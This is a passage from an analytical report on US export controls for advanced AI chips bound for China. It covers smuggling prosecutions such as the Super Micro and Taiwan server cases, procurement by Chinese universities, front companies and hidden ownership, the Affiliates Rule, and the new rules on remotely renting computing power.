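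The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers there overall. Press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value smuggled, but the indictment gives a specific value only for the servers sent in those weeks.

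The alleged scheme got past Super Micro's internal approval process with false documents that named the intermediary as the end user. Super Micro audited the intermediary's stock in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it that December. Prosecutors say that the warehouse held non-working replicas both times, and that the real servers had already gone to China. The defendants had allegedly prepared thousands of replicas and put serial-number labels on some before the government's visit.

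Inspectors who count boxes and compare serial numbers are checking only the labels. Because the servers were in storage, the inspectors had no obvious reason to expect them to be running. They could have switched on a random sample, which would have exposed any replicas in it. The storage was also suspicious, since AI servers lose value quickly and a genuine cloud company has good reason to install them promptly.

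Sun's plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme was real. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment had accused him of staging the December display and lying to the Commerce officer. His plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw denied the charges in April. Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) reported that Liaw's trial was delayed until 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro, which could yield documents that help the defence.

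Super Micro has since dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, Fortune (2026) reports, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has asked it for documents about customers. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

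The Justice Department's account refers only to "customers in China". Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* cites a report that the servers went to a Thai company and then to Alibaba, which denies it. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, but even if the report is right, a sale to a large commercial cloud company would not show that the PLA used the servers.

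### A site visit in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors have brought their own case over Super Micro servers, these with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. In August 2026 they charged eight people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and another at Super Micro's local subsidiary, with breach of trust and forgery. The account below comes from UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese report on a pre-trial hearing, and the court has not yet tested that account.

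A company called Feihu declared in September 2025 that it was the end user of 130 servers, would install them in a rented data centre in Taiwan and would not export them. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro visited the data centre on 10 September. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager knew Feihu had only a price quotation, not a lease, and that the space could not hold 130 servers. He allegedly hid this from the colleagues doing the check. Another company placed the order and advanced the money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Feihu's funds came from.

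Space and electricity are among the harder things for a buyer to fake, and 130 such servers would need well over a megawatt. According to prosecutors, the visit failed because someone responsible for the sale hid the answer from the people checking it. Nvidia told Bloomberg that its investigation found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion by other companies' staff.

The prosecutors' figures trace the servers after delivery in unusual detail:

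| Shipment | Servers | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 16 | Straight to China | Reached customer A |
| January 2026 | 26 | Through Indonesia | Reached customer B |
| February 2026 | 24 | Through Indonesia | Reached customer A |
| After the last delivery | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Sent on to customer B |
| After the last delivery | 56 | Declared for Japan | Stopped in Taiwan |

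In total, 74 servers went to China and 56 never left. Customs officials stopped the last lot by asking for a strategic-goods export permit, and the trader who applied for it was allegedly exposed by forged data. The government permit check succeeded where the private site visit had failed, but only after more than half of the order had gone.

The project manager from the data centre has denied guilt. He compared his employer to a landlord and said that customers often move servers and that he had believed the machines were going to Japan. Another defendant is on the run.

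### An alleged sale to the Chinese government

In the smuggling case that comes closest to naming a state buyer, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware and selling Nvidia servers to the Chinese government. He faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

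Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could be shipped without a licence at the time. Freight forwarders then allegedly sent the servers on to China. The indictment cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million and a packing list for shipping them from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. It alleges that a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

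If the email is genuine, it is unusually direct evidence that specific servers went to China, but it does not show who uses them. "The Chinese government" could mean a ministry, a city's data centre or a military institute, and the newspaper's account of the indictment does not specify which.

False paperwork also appears in smaller prosecutions. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced charges against four people accused of using fake contracts to send Nvidia chips to China through other countries. In a separate California case, a judge sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026).

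### Super Micro servers at Chinese universities

Shortly after the Super Micro arrests, Reuters reported that four Chinese universities had bought the company's machines with restricted Nvidia chips. Two of them do research for the PLA. Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025. Beihang University, an aerospace and defence research centre, acquired a workstation with four A100s in March 2026. These details come from 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which relays the Reuters report and says it is unclear how the universities obtained the machines.

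3DTested asks whether these universities ordered the smuggled servers, but the chips involved suggest they did not. The indictment concerns servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips, according to The Indian Express, while the two purchases that 3DTested describes involved A100s. Super Micro could have sold A100 machines to an unlisted Chinese customer without a licence before October 2022, and one of those could have been resold since. A reseller can also put an A100 into a Super Micro workstation that was sold without one. The Super Micro brand therefore does not show who sold the computer to the university.

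The finding still shows that a restricted chip inside a US company's product can reach a defence university years after the controls began. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend export licences for China and its intermediaries until the matter was resolved.

### The last sale

The sellers named in Chinese award notices for these chips are usually small domestic companies. Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, which won Northwestern Polytechnical's order for two H200s in October 2026, is typical. BIS normally refuses licences for listed universities, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). So if two genuine H200s reached the university's management school, someone very probably broke US rules, whichever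 route the chips took.

Prices give a rough idea of how scarce the chips are in China. Hsu's agreement with Lenovo works out at a little under $23,000 per chip for a mixture of H100s and H200s. At 2026 exchange rates, Shenzhen University agreed to pay about $38,000 for each H100 in September, and Northwestern Polytechnical about $65,000 for each H200 in October. The H200 price suggests a large markup. The H100 price is less clear evidence of one, because the servers in Lui's alleged order cost about $35,000 per H100, including the rest of the machine, if each held the usual eight. University prices may also cover installation and a warranty, and bulk buyers normally pay less. Any markup on an H100 in China does not seem large enough to make it too expensive for a university department.

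A purchase by the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chip was restricted. The centre, also called the Shandong Computing Center, has been on the Entity List since 2021. On 17 June 2026 a government procurement website announced that Qiyuan Jiasu, a Tianjin company, had won the centre's order for AI workstations and graphics cards at 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The product list includes "RTX5090", the name of an Nvidia graphics card, and "DGXSpark", the name of a small desktop AI computer.

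Any buyer in China needs a licence for the standard RTX 5090. Nvidia also made versions for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D and D v2, and a purchasing officer could easily have left off the suffix. The DGX Spark is sold openly in China, and Nvidia's Chinese website lists places to buy it. A dealer can therefore stock it legally and still need a licence to sell one to the Jinan centre, because the Entity List restrictions on the centre also cover ordinary US technology.

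The notice describes the goods only as "one batch", and the budget would not cover many of them. The notice lists the brand as Yixin, which belongs to Qiyuan Jiasu, so a search for "Nvidia" in the brand column would miss the order. Radio Free Asia's headline says that the centre "still gets" Nvidia products, but an award notice does not prove that the goods arrived.

### Where the trail breaks

The smuggling cases and the procurement records differ greatly in scale. Hsu ordered more than 7,000 chips, and the 74 servers that allegedly left Taiwan for China would hold almost 600 if each had eight. The outright purchases by Chinese institutions that Reuters described were for one to eight chips each. Some importers may split large consignments and sell part of them to small resellers. A separate trade in single servers, too small to attract prosecutors, could equally supply the university orders.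 None of the court papers described here trace a consignment to a Chinese reseller that later won a university tender.

Chinese award notices typically leave out serial numbers, so an outsider cannot tell from the documents whether an H100 in a smuggling indictment is the same one a university ordered.

US prosecutors also have little need to identify the final user. To convict someone of exporting an H100 to China without a licence, they have to prove that the chip was bound for China and that the defendant knew a licence was necessary. The charge does not depend on whether the buyer was a game developer or a missile institute, and most witnesses and documents that could identify the buyer are in China. The absence of PLA units from the indictments is therefore weak evidence that the PLA received none of the chips.

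Liaw's trial may reveal some of the missing information. According to the indictment, the defendants and their brokers exchanged encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers, so prosecutors may already have delivery addresses. If they present those in court in March 2027, researchers could compare them with the addresses of suppliers in Chinese tenders.

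## Front companies and hidden ownership

A shared address can link two companies with different names. Sellers need such links as much as researchers do, because a list search fails when the buyer uses a name that BIS has not recorded, or when the buyer is a separate company that BIS has never listed, even if it works closely with a listed one.

The documented cases fall into four patterns, which US rules treat differently:

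- An alias is another name for the listed organisation itself. Selling to the alias breaks the rules in the same way as selling to the organisation.
- An unlisted subsidiary is a separate company that a listed one owns, in whole or in part. While BIS keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold, the parent's listing does not cover it.
- A new firm started by a listed firm's people may do similar work for the same customers, even if the listed firm owns none of it.
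- An outside intermediary buys for someone else. It may have no tie to the listed party beyond the sale, but the seller still needs a licence if the listed party is the end user.

Strictly, a front company hides the real buyer, but officials and journalists sometimes use the term for all of these, including the many subsidiaries that trade openly under the parent's brand.

### An alias for a military university

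BIS put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission, on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. NUDT had used American processors to build the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed China was using in nuclear weapons work. Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes electronic design automation tools, the software and specialised machines engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacture. Its Chinese subsidiary had been selling these tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) since 2002.

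CSCC was the university under another name, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, whose allegations Cadence admitted. The subsidiary's database listed the customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, while the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road. BIS did not add CSCC to the university's entry until June 2022, 21 months after Cadence had stopped selling to it, so a name search would have found nothing throughout the illegal sales. An address search might have done better, because BIS had added two other Deya Road numbers to the entry in June 2019, but Cadence had the wrong street on file.

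Cadence's sales staff in China knew that the customer they called CSCC was the university. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need licences, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff sent training invitations for CSCC's people to the university's School of Computer. In 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and one technician described a site he had visited as a "military based campus".

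Employees in China hid much of this from Cadence's compliance staff, but its finance department had its own warning signs. Credit managers had reviewed CSCC since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts. In April 2020 one of them wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague could find nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million worth of goods to CSCC. In January 2019 it had also asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but a customer using an alias could sign such a letter anyway.

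Cadence's US lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change to the military end-user rule made the company look more closely at what its customers did. Name checks had missed the buyer for more than five years.

Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. CSCC and Phytium shared personnel, and one Cadence employee called them "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and design technology to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. This broke General Prohibition 10 because Cadence had reason to know that the earlier exports were illegal. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, eight days before BIS listed Phytium too.

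BIS counted 56 illegal sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million:

| Type of transaction | Number | Value (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Design hardware sold | 10 | 22.0 |
| Design software sold | 17 | 2.6 |
| Chip-design technology sold | 7 | 10.8 |
| Hardware and related software lent | 22 | 9.9 |

The Justice Department counts at least 59 exports. In July 2025 Cadence agreed, subject to a judge's approval, to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in total, about three times the value of the goods in BIS's count. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) also describes the sales to Phytium. Cadence's tools can help a university design its own processors, but none of the charges concerned AI chips.

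Cadence also failed to cut off customers it had correctly identified. Huawei, SMIC and a Russian chipmaker could still download its software after BIS had listed them and Cadence had closed their accounts, although Cadence did not give them the keys to use most of it.

### Subsidiaries with the parent's name

Inspur Group is a large Chinese cloud-computing and server company. BIS added the group to the Entity List in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until 25 March 2025. Five of them are in mainland China or Hong Kong and one is in Taiwan. BIS stated in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it listed the subsidiaries because they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire US goods for projects of the Chinese government or armed forces. BIS set a licence policy of denial for all six and gave them a footnote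 4 designation, which extends the controls to many foreign-made goods.

For two years, a seller could supply an Inspur subsidiary with goods that needed no licence for other Chinese buyers, provided the goods were not going on to the listed parent or to another restricted use. A list search might have turned up the parent's name, but the parent's entry did not cover legally separate subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* says that some of the subsidiaries were used to get round the 2023 listing. BIS's notice describes purchases for military supercomputing but does not say that the parent set up or used the subsidiaries to evade its listing.

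The BIS entry for one subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, lists eight aliases, including IEIT Systems and Wave Electronic Information Industry. "Wave" is a literal translation of Langchao, the group's Chinese name. The entry also lists number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road in Jinan, which look like three versions of one address. Such variations can be deliberate or come from careless translation, so an unfamiliar English name is weak evidence of concealment.

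The case concerns servers and supercomputers. BIS did not say which US goods the subsidiaries had bought, so it is unclear whether the goods included restricted AI chips.

### A new firm with former staff

BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, in June 2019 for building machines that military users operated. Asia Times reports, from public information, that about 200 former Sugon employees formed Nettrix, another server maker, that December under a manager named Qin Xiaoning. It says the aim was to keep access to US technology. It also cites a New York Times report, based on procurement documents, that Nettrix had sold servers to several of Sugon's customers. Nettrix's customers included universities that host defence laboratories.

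Nettrix denied helping Sugon get round US sanctions and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon said it had laid off hundreds of employees after the listing. Laid-off engineers might well start a rival company and sell to customers they already knew, so the timing alone cannot show that Sugon was behind Nettrix.

BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in March 2025, more than five years after its founding. According to BIS, Nettrix had helped to develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which are among the fastest in the world, and had provided Sugon with "significant manufacturing capabilities". This suggests that Nettrix worked with Sugon after the staff left, which is stronger evidence of a link than their career histories. BIS did not mention in the notice who founded Nettrix or claim that Sugon owned any of it. A seller who had checked the shareholders in, say, 2021 might therefore have found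 no reason to refuse an order. The managers' names would have been more useful, but no US rule applies Entity List restrictions to a company because its managers once worked for a listed one.

### An outside intermediary

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, is the best-known company alleged to have acted as an outside intermediary, in its case for chip manufacturing. In October 2024, news reports said that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, had found a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei AI accelerator. TSMC needs a US licence to make such chips for Huawei. The processor reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025.

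The match is good evidence that a chip made to Sophgo's order, or to the same design, reached Huawei. It does not show who passed the chip on, and no court has ruled on the matter. Sophgo was also harder to screen than a newly registered trading company because it designed and sold its own chips. However, a factory sees the chip's design, which a distributor does not. If the design is too powerful for the product the customer describes, the factory can ask why before it makes any chips.

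The intermediaries for finished chips are usually resellers, such as those that win university tenders. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each, close to the price of one server with eight H100s in the case against Greg Lui. A company that handles one server at a time needs little money and few staff, and it doesn't need to share any shareholders with the buyer.

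### What the Affiliates Rule changes

BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule mainly for subsidiaries such as Inspur's. Until September 2025, BIS applied its "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covered the named company and any branch in the same country that was not a separate legal entity.

The standard also had a geographical gap, as BIS explains in the rule's text (Federal Register, 2025). If BIS listed a company under China, the listing did not cover the company's sales office in Malaysia unless BIS also listed the office there or the goods were meant for the company in China. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide. These limits apply again while the rule is on hold.

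When the rule is in force, Entity List restrictions also apply to any foreign company if one or more listed parties own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. The same test applies to owners on the Military End-User List or under some Treasury sanctions. BIS adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. It based the test on one the Treasury has long used for financial sanctions.

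The table applies the test to five buyers. The middle column gives the listed owners' share of each buyer, calculated by multiplying the stakes at each step of the ownership chain, as an investor would to work out a share of the profits.

| Who owns the buyer | Listed owners' share | Covered when the rule is in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies A and B hold 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Listed companies A and B hold 30% and 19% | 49% | No, but a red flag |
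| Listed company A holds 50% of C, which holds 50% of the buyer | 25% | Yes |
| Listed company A holds 49% of C, which holds all of the buyer | 49% | No, but a red flag |
| Listed company A holds 45% and appoints most of the board | 45% | No, but a red flag |

If two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a buyer, BIS adds their stakes together, even though neither could control the buyer alone and they may not even know each other. The combined 50% is enough because the test does not require a majority. A seller would still need a licence even if an unlisted investor owned the other half and ran the company.

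The owners may face different restrictions. Suppose exports to A need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while exports to B need one only for items on the US control list, with case-by-case review. A's terms then apply to the buyer, under what BIS calls the rule of most restrictiveness. They would apply even if A held the 20% and B the 30%, because the size of each stake does not matter once the total reaches half. If the owners have different footnotes, foreign-made goods covered by either footnote need a licence. A licence exception is available only if both owners qualify for it.

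**Two successive holdings of 50%.** Company C is covered because A, a listed company, owns half of it. BIS then treats C as if it were listed itself, so C's 50% stake in the buyer means the buyer is covered too. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and corporate ownership, explains that the calculation starts again at each level. A company half owned by the buyer would also be covered, although A's share of its profits would be only 12.5%.

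If A holds 49% of C, that stake does not make C or its subsidiaries covered, even if C owns the subsidiaries outright. A buyer can therefore remain unrestricted when a listed company is entitled to nearly half of its profits, yet be restricted when another listed company has only an indirect quarter share.

A listed company that owns 45% of a buyer and controls its board may choose the managers and approve every large purchase, but the Affiliates Rule does not automatically cover the buyer. BIS confirmed in its published answers to exporters that control without 50% ownership does not trigger the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. Such control is still a red flag. BIS can also list the buyer by name, but that is the slow procedure the rule was meant to replace.

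Restrictions on a listed company extend to its subsidiaries but not to an unlisted parent, though BIS advises sellers to be careful with the parent.

### When the seller cannot identify the owner

A company's shareholders are harder to check than its name. Suppose a listed company holds 45% of a buyer, two private investors hold 47%, and the remaining 8% belongs to a company in a jurisdiction that keeps ownership secret. If the listed company also owns that 8%, its total is 53% and the rule covers the buyer.

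Under Red Flag 29, a new warning sign in BIS's guidance, a seller that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign buyer has an "affirmative duty" to find out how much. If it cannot, it must get a licence or find an exception that applies before shipping. The licence application must name the listed owners and describe how the seller tried to establish their stakes. If BIS finds that their stakes total less than half, it returns the application and tells the seller that no licence is needed.

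The rule is less explicit about a seller that has no reason to think a listed party is involved. The seller can ship without a licence, but it is liable if a listed party turns out to own at least half of the buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* notes that BIS enforces the test on a strict liability basis. The seller's knowledge therefore affects the size of the penalty, but not whether there was a violation. Strict liability also applies to sales to parties on the Entity List, but a seller can look those parties up, while no government database lists the companies that meet the 50% test.

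### Which cases the test would have caught

Applied to the four patterns, the rule turns out to be narrower than its critics and supporters sometimes suggest.

| Case | Goods | Effect of the 50% test |
|---|---|---|
| CSCC | Chip-design tools | None, because CSCC was the listed university itself |
| Phytium, before its own listing | Chip-design tools | Unclear; BIS describes shared staff, not a shareholding |
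| Inspur's six subsidiaries | Servers and supercomputers | Would have covered any that the group owned by half or more |
| Nettrix, before its own listing | Servers and supercomputers | None, unless a listed party owned half of it |
| Sophgo, before its own listing | Chip manufacture | None, unless a listed party owned half of it |

Even the Inspur row is uncertain, because BIS's notice calls the six companies subsidiaries but does not give the group's stake in each. Inspur Electronic Information is publicly traded, and a parent can control such a company with well under half of the shares.

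For the most advanced chips, which Chinese buyers already need a licence to obtain, the rule would mainly change how BIS reviews the application. An unlisted subsidiary in China that wants an H200 can currently ask for case-by-case review. Under the rule, BIS would apply the review policy of the subsidiary's listed owner, which is often a presumption or policy of denial. While the rule is on hold, the licensing officer can still refuse because of the listed owner, but has to notice the connection and decide that it matters. The rule would have more effect on processors below the thresholds and on ordinary computers and networking equipment, which an unlisted subsidiary can usually buy without a licence.

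The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, which leaves a gap inside the United States. Aivres, a California server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of goods to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a September 2026 New York Times report relayed by Asia Times. More than $3 billion of that was for computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the report says the servers ultimately served Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware mentions claims that Inspur owns part of Aivres, but does not establish them. Even if Inspur owned all of it, the rule would not stop Nvidia from selling chips to Aivres in California. Aivres would need a licence only for exports that other US rules restrict.

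### The case for the rule and exporters' objections

BIS mainly argues that a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than the government can list it. BIS listed Inspur Group two years before it listed the company's subsidiaries, which supports this argument. Under the old standard, BIS repeatedly published rules to add subsidiaries one at a time, which took staff away from other work. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, presented the new rule as part of "closing the loopholes", according to Mondaq.

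BIS also argued that the extra work should be manageable because companies already check for 50% ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions. It expected about 245 more licence applications and 35 more requests for removal or exemption each year. It asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

Those estimates count only the cases that end in paperwork for BIS, so they leave out checks on buyers that turn out to have no listed owner, which will be most buyers. BIS concedes that the rule may take companies more time and money than searching a list. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* calls the duty to investigate ownership "eye-popping". According to WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025), a company that cannot establish who owns a foreign buyer may be unable to make the sale. An honest private company in a country with poor records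 could lose its supplier as a result.

The comparison with Treasury sanctions is only partly convincing. A large US bank or manufacturer probably has a system for tracing owners and can add the Entity List to it. A small distributor in Malaysia that resells US-made servers may never have needed one, yet the export rules apply to its resales too. However, many of the loudest warnings come from law firms and data companies that sell compliance advice and therefore have an interest in making the task sound difficult. The Federal Register's page for the rule recorded 29 public comments, which BIS has not yet responded to but says it will consider in future rules.

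Supporters of tighter controls have a different reason to be dissatisfied, since companies can avoid the rule. A buyer can hide its owner behind a nominee, a person or company that holds shares for somebody else, so that the seller's search gives a false result. A company on a US restricted list can also cut its stake in a subsidiary from 50% to 49% and keep its seats on the board. The rule therefore works best against subsidiaries whose ownership is on record, and relies on the red flags for the rest.

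To soften the immediate effects, BIS issued a temporary general licence allowing sales to listed companies' unlisted affiliates in a group of mostly allied countries. The licence also covered some joint ventures elsewhere if the other partner was from the United States or an allied country. An affiliate could also ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption by showing that it was unlikely to pass goods to its listed owner.

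### Beijing's objections and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day before its formal publication. China's Commerce Ministry condemned it, saying it harmed the affected companies' legitimate interests and disrupted international trade and supply chains. Beijing saw the rule as unusually broad because earlier listings had singled out companies for their own conduct, while this rule restricted subsidiaries all at once, without any finding that a particular one had done something wrong. BIS responds that ownership by a listed company is itself a diversion risk, and that a subsidiary can apply for an exemption.

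On 9 October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and each government agreed to suspend its new measures for a year. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The exchange suggests that Beijing considered the US rule damaging, but the truce also covered other disputes, so it is hard to say how much China conceded to get this one rule suspended.

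The suspension of the Affiliates Rule began on 10 November 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension applied to every country, although the US had agreed it with China, so subsidiaries of listed Russian companies also benefited. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, when the rule would return unless the agency extended the suspension.

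In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last another two months. BIS then extended the rule's suspension to match, until 10 January 2027, which also keeps Red Flag 29 on hold. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts, but National Law Review expects Washington to keep using it as a negotiating tool, which could mean another extension, a revised rule or an abrupt return. According to the same article, a former BIS official says large companies are already changing their contracts in preparation.

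Less than a month after the November 2025 suspension began, the Republican chairmen of four House committees pushed for more scrutiny, asking the Commerce Department to investigate several companies as possible technology threats. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads their letter as a sign of close attention to unlisted affiliates of Chinese technology firms.

In the meantime, a seller that supplies a listed company's separate subsidiary cannot ignore the connection. According to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, a sale would probably break the rules if the subsidiary "acts as an agent, a front, or a shell company" for its listed parent. For example, if an unlisted Inspur affiliate had ordered servers for its own offices, the seller could have filled the order, provided that the goods needed no licence for other reasons. If the delivery address had belonged to the listed parent, the seller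 would have had to ask why before filling the order.

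## Renting computing power instead of buying chips

A Chinese university that rents computing power does not need a front company, because it never buys a chip. The server stays in the provider's building. The university logs in over the internet, uploads a program and data, and downloads the result, such as a retrained model or a simulation of airflow over a wing.

Until November 2026, BIS treated most rentals of computing power differently from chip sales. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or passes to a new user, and a rented chip stays where it is. In a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about the rules), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing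 Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS gave that answer thirteen years before it controlled the A100, and the chip controls did not change it. A company in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 in 2023 could rent one in Singapore, and could generally bring home the model it trained there. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training), but BIS never enforced it.

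By the same reasoning, the Entity List did little to stop a listed university from renting computing power. A listing restricts the supply of items to the university, and a provider that only rents out access to its servers supplies no items. The restriction arguably did apply if the company that sold the server knew it was meant for the university.

### Where the server stands

A provider inside China must first get the chips into the country. Like a reseller, it can only get H200s through licensed imports or smuggling, but its A100s and A800s may be old stock.

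A provider in a third country could usually import the same chips without a licence if it was not headquartered in China and did not intend to send them on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened. The article attributes this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers and, probably, to some smuggling. Import figures do not distinguish between the two, since a server that a Malaysian company rents to a Chinese customer and one that it smuggles to China both appear as Malaysian imports.

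Public records often don't show where the rented servers are, and this is the case for Northwestern Polytechnical University's rentals. Even a Chinese supplier can rent capacity from a foreign data centre and pass the login details to the university. A laboratory with sensitive military data has reason to prefer a server in China, but a department adapting an openly available model may not care where the server is.

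A Bloomberg review published in June 2026 found that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces and defence industry were seeking access to H200s. This is good evidence of demand among the institutions under the strictest US controls. It does not show that any of the seven got access, and any that did could have used a server inside or outside China. If each wanted one eight-chip server, they would need 56 chips in total, which a single medium-sized data centre could supply without buying more.

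### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, operated data centres in South-east Asia that served Chinese clients. US officials were investigating whether it had smuggled some chips into China, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting. The company denies wrongdoing.

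Renting computing power to Chinese clients is separate from smuggling chips, but it made smuggling harder to investigate. Sellers normally look for warning signs such as a large order or a link to China. A cloud company had an innocent explanation for both, because it needs thousands of chips and BIS at the time regarded renting as outside its rules.

An inspector can test the smuggling allegation by visiting the data centres and comparing the servers with the sales records, as long as the machines are switched on. To find out who used the chips, the inspector would also need the operator's customer accounts, and even then a user in Beijing could be using an account in the name of a Singapore company.

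The inquiry into Megaspeed opened in 2024. In November 2026, The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that the government had wanted to put the company on a restricted list, and BIS did so later that month. Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, but other sellers had no public warning until the listing. The listing restricts new hardware and spare parts but does not shut down the servers Megaspeed already has.

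### What section 744.24 requires

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence".

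The section first requires suppliers to get a licence before equipping a data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to a customer headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for most direct sales of chips to China.

The licence requirement also applies to the operator after the chips have arrived. Suppose a German data centre buys 2,000 H200s for European customers and a year later rents 800 of them to the Munich subsidiary of a Chinese car maker. The chips stay where they are and keep the same owner, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that data centres belonging to US companies get no exception.

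Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the restriction also applies when a customer outside China trains a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one, or merely provides one. If a Singapore software firm rented 800 H200s to train a model and supplied it to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre could need a licence even though its own customer was Singaporean. Few data centres ask who will use their customers' products, and existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

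Operators also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* rule, which exempts some foreign-made goods from US control if they contain only a small share of controlled US parts.

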